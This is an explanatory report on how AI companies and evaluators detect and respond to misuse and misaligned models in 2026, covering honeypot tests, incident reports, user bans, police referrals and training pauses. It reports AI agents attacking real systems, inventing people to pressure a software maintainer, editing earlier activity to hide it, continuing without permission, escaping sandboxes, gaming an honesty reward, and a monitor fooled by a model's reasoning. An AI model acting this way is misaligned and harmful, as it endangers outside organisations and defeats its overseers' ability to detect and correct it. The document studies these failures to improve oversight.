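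Criminals don't ask models for mediocre research, so a company has neither a misuse classifier for it nor a collection of confirmed cases to train one on. Lowering the threshold of a cyber classifier would flag more legitimate security work, but it wouldn't detect that a comparison was missing from an experiment. Someone has to judge the quality of the work, for example by repeating the experiment or giving the same task to another model. Astra's weaker work on some safety research, which OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag, resembled this kind of harm more than the Hugging Face attack did.

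Sabotaged code falls in between, because a cyber classifier may recognise a program that attacks another computer but would probably miss a security hole like the one in Shah and colleagues' example, which could pass for an ordinary programming mistake.

### A trap built from the same test

OpenAI also used the incident to compare how its models behave in a similar situation. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, which are fake, off-limits targets. A model could work on its task or try to break into the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, targeted the honeypots in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it didn't get this result just by giving up.

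This test is evidence about the models rather than the safeguards. It ran in a simulation with the safeguards in observation-only mode, so they could not block anything. Such a mode would normally let a company count how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts its classifiers flagged. That count would be much better evidence for the claim about Hugging Face than anything OpenAI has published, but OpenAI gives only the rates at which the models made such attempts.

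OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran either. If Astra avoided the trap in all of 100 tests, the true rate at which it falls into the trap could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 tests, the limit would be about 0.3%. OpenAI had also strengthened its alignment training after the incident, so Astra may do better on a test modelled on the incident than in other situations. OpenAI also found elsewhere that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to suspect that it is in a test.

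A second test began each run just after auto-review had refused a command. The model could stop, look for a safer method, try a similar command again, or bypass the review by exploiting a weakness in the setup. Astra never tried to bypass the review. This affects the earlier calculation because the safeguard has far fewer attempts to catch when a model accepts a refusal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had kept trying new routes for days.

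### AISI's tests without classifiers

In August, UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own, and Willison wrote, "It happened again." AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

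In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

Like OpenAI, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out the most the models could do. It had also deliberately given the models internet access, so no agent had to escape from anything. It had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

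AISI advises caution about the results. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without these errors. AISI had not told the agents to avoid outside targets, and it can't say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

Astra behaved similarly in simulated tests that outsiders ran before its release in September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* drew attention to these tests, which OpenAI described in Astra's system card but left out of its launch announcement. Astra attempted attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

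Socket argued that these findings undercut OpenAI's portrayal of Astra as a far better-behaved model. The findings do at least show that Astra's perfect score in the trap test doesn't carry over to every setting.

A test with the classifiers off can show how often an agent does something a classifier should catch, but not how reliably the classifier would catch it. AISI could run the stored transcripts through a classifier afterwards to find the first action it flags, but the rest of the transcript wouldn't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. A block might have ended the attempt, or the agent might have looked for another way, as the one in the July incident did when a person challenged it. The classifier might also flag the malicious code but pass the friendly messages from invented people, and the transcript can't show whether the agent would have succeeded with the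 messages alone.

To find out, AISI or OpenAI would have to run the same challenges in simulation, with the classifiers on and then off, and compare the number of completed attacks. They would also need to count how often the classifiers blocked hacking that the challenge required. A classifier that blocked all hacking, authorised or not, would protect outsiders but leave the company unable to measure what the model can do.

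## What happens after a flag: banning a user and stopping a model

AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing the unusual traffic, which ended the agents' activity. A company can close a customer's account just as quickly, but the customer can still open another account, use a competitor's model or do the harm without AI. Companies therefore treat people and models very differently once a reviewer confirms a case.

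### Warnings, bans and appeals

OpenAI considers how serious a violation is and whether the user has broken its rules before when it chooses a penalty. The mildest is a warning, which doesn't restrict the account. OpenAI can also suspend the account temporarily, or close it permanently for repeated or serious violations. Under rules OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, ChatGPT can also end a conversation that shows signs of possible violence. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that the company may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

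OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does when its software flags a user who may be planning an attack. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation and the ones around it, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a warning sign without determining what the person meant. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a more detailed review. A ban may also cover the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect any new ones.

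A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds. The appeal is in effect a second audit, in which the user has a strong reason to explain what the first reviewer misunderstood. However, appeals can correct only false positives, because users who should have been banned but weren't have no reason to appeal. A company that judged its reviewers by how many of their bans were reversed on appeal would learn nothing about the harmful cases they dismissed.

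If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk against set criteria. It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Referring a user to the police requires stronger evidence than banning them because a mistake can do more damage. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, predicted that stricter reporting would wrongly flag more users. He recalled that automatic reports of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath.

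### The account OpenAI had already banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's software had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required.

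The monitor had flagged the right person, and reviewers had confirmed that she was breaking the rules. But OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, an officer confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. In Futurism, Al-Sibai quoted an earlier rule that allowed reviewers to refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Under the new criteria, the risk still has to be imminent and credible, but the user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

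She also wrote that OpenAI had begun this work with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have reconsidered the case, but only by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. The Canadian government later asked it to review earlier flags. Any company that changes its threshold has to decide whether to review closed cases, because the new rule might lead to a different decision.

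O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for keeping these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. In September the province sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported that the suit concerned the company's failure to notify the authorities.

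Outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers decided reasonably, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share them with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A referral might not have prevented the shooting, since the police would have had to find grounds to act.

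If a company reported every banned user, the police would receive many reports about people who never attack anyone. Suppose a company bans 10,000 people a year over violent conversations, and five of them later attack someone. If it reported all 10,000, the police would receive 2,000 reports for each attacker. If reviewers picked out 200 cases that included four of the five attackers, the police would receive 50 reports for each attacker reported, but the company would not report the fifth.

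OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. With hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one user in a million. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, so the figure doesn't show how much its practice has changed. It also doesn't show how many reports were justified or how many dangerous users the reviewers missed. The company's first Community Safety Report may include more information. It is due in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

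Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counted two voluntary referrals within six weeks and noted that the company had published no threshold for either.

### Stopping a model

Reviewers who are unsure about a user's plans don't call the police, but companies give a model less benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the company's internal monitoring. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

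This makes sense because a wrongly paused task can usually start again. The rule also addresses part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack, when on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. But it would have helped only if they had recognised that they didn't understand what the agents were doing.

Anthropic built a faster version in August 2026 for its tests of hacking ability. A classifier looks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

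If stopping one task isn't enough, the company can stop using the model for some or all purposes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting that work resume. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

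The next step is to pause training. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause.

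Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some training. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and suspended the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

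OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences, then repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October.

| Company | What it paused in 2026 | How long |
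|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, from April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after the July attack | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, after its own incidents | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, from September | 11 days |

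OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, it will keep doing so until better safeguards justify a change, but it has not said what would count as better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

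Most of the work the companies describe doing during these pauses was on the model's surroundings, such as sandboxes, network controls and monitors. These changes can make it safe to restart the model, consistent with the idea of AI control, but they don't show that the model's tendency to act as it did has gone. OpenAI did say it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run.

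### What companies make public

Companies can disclose much more about a model's behaviour in a test than about a user's conversations, which are private. OpenAI publishes summaries of misuse. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) covers one from February 2026, which described banned accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. By contrast, Anthropic published the transcript of its worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it.

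Publishing the evidence matters because a company's first account may be wrong. Anthropic initially said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, giving them a chance to check their own systems.

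### Many copies of one suspect

Banning a user removes one person, but ending an agent's task leaves every other copy of the model running on the same weights. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 on the same test all attacked the same real company.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three incidents. Transcripts it had overlooked turned out to include a fourth. It then ran a quick scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents but no others as serious. Misuse monitoring uses the same two-stage method, but in this search the reviewer belonged to the same family as the models being investigated.

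Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with added evidence that the systems under attack were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. A single transcript can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

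Anthropic also tested its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The misuse classifiers that protect its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. OpenAI has given less detail about its own safeguards. Anthropic's results support the idea that a misuse classifier can stop a misaligned model, but they cover only three cases, all of them attacks on computer systems.

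Shared weights also make repairs easier. A developer that corrects a fault in a model's weights corrects it in every copy it runs, whereas a company can't change its malicious users' intentions. But the repair may be incomplete. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Whenever the newer models did, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act on the real internet.

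### Returning users and expensive pauses

After the police named the Tumbler Ridge shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had failed to link it to her banned account. Identity checks like those in Greenblatt's plan would make it harder for banned users to return, though many users have good reasons not to hand over a passport.

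Unlike a banned user, a model can't open a new account, and as long as nobody has stolen the weights, the developer decides whether it runs. The greater danger is that the developer will bring it back too early, or release a successor with the same fault, because keeping it switched off is expensive.

A company that bans a user loses one customer, whereas OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, while Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers add about 1%. The two systems do different jobs, but the difference in computing helps explain why OpenAI did not previously monitor all of its internal work so closely. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.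 It did most of that work before the July incidents, in response to its models' growing abilities.

Competition gives companies another reason not to stop a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that Anthropic had once pledged to pause under certain conditions but withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals carried on. A company that believes this, rightly or not, will want very strong evidence before it stops.

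This gives staff a reason to explain flags away. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for too long. It doesn't say why, though it was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It is now making flags harder to dismiss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar purpose, because it requires staff to prove that an alarm is false instead of making someone else prove that it is real.

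### Punishment as a deterrent

The threat of prosecution may discourage people whom a monitor would never catch. A fraudster who expects to make a few thousand dollars may decide the money isn't worth the risk of prison. The threat is much weaker against a spy whose own government protects them, or against someone who doesn't expect to survive the crime, which may have been true of the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

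Courts can't imprison a model, and it is unclear whether threatening one would do any good. A developer could tell the model that it will retrain or delete any copy that misbehaves. A scheming model might then behave well, or it might only take more care not to get caught. People react in both ways too, but lawmakers can draw on long experience of how people respond to punishment. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that the prospect of being observed can have the opposite of a deterrent's intended effect by making a model less candid.

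Clear rules can help even without a threat. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. But the clues work by informing the model, so they would be of little use against a model that already knew it was breaking the rules.

The law can still pressure the developer. British Columbia's lawsuit is against OpenAI, and a company whose model attacked someone could face a similar claim. Fear of being sued might make developers stop a suspicious model sooner, but it might also make them slower to admit what happened.

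### Learning from what the monitor catches

A company can also use a confirmed case of misuse to train its monitor. OpenAI says it adjusts its detection methods in response to how people use its products. Adding caught attacks to a classifier's training data usually improves the classifier, and sometimes a few examples are enough, as they were for the probes McKenzie and colleagues tested.

Attacks that a monitor missed are even more useful for improving it than the ones it caught, because it already recognises something about those. Missed attacks are usually found some other way, as the second Tumbler Ridge account was. Attackers will adapt to the improved classifier, but they have to use refusals and bans to work out what has changed. The company trains only the monitor, and attackers take no part in the training.

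When the suspect is a model, the developer can also train it, but Shah and colleagues warned against using the monitor's verdicts for this. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

Anthropic encountered a related problem in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and restarted from a version that had not yet learned these habits. When it later put a new monitor into its training environments, it modified the monitor to give the model no incentive to evade it.

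Developers can also create this incentive by accident. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some of its training runs to reward or penalise the chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online community. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was checking its own models, and brief accidental exposure may have much less effect than deliberate training.

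A safer use of the flags is to find out what taught the model to misbehave. During its month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for faults such as being impossible to complete without cheating, and put them back only after repairing them. To test the effect of such tasks, it trained a model on 80 that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training misbehaved less. Removing faulty tasks eliminates one cause of misalignment without teaching the model anything about the monitor.

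Developers still need to check whether a repair worked. If they keep adjusting the training until a monitor stops raising flags, they may end up choosing a model that is good at passing that monitor. They can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of the process, as Anthropic did when it measured whether additional alignment training had reduced biased reasoning. Outside investigators can add tests the training team has never seen. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.
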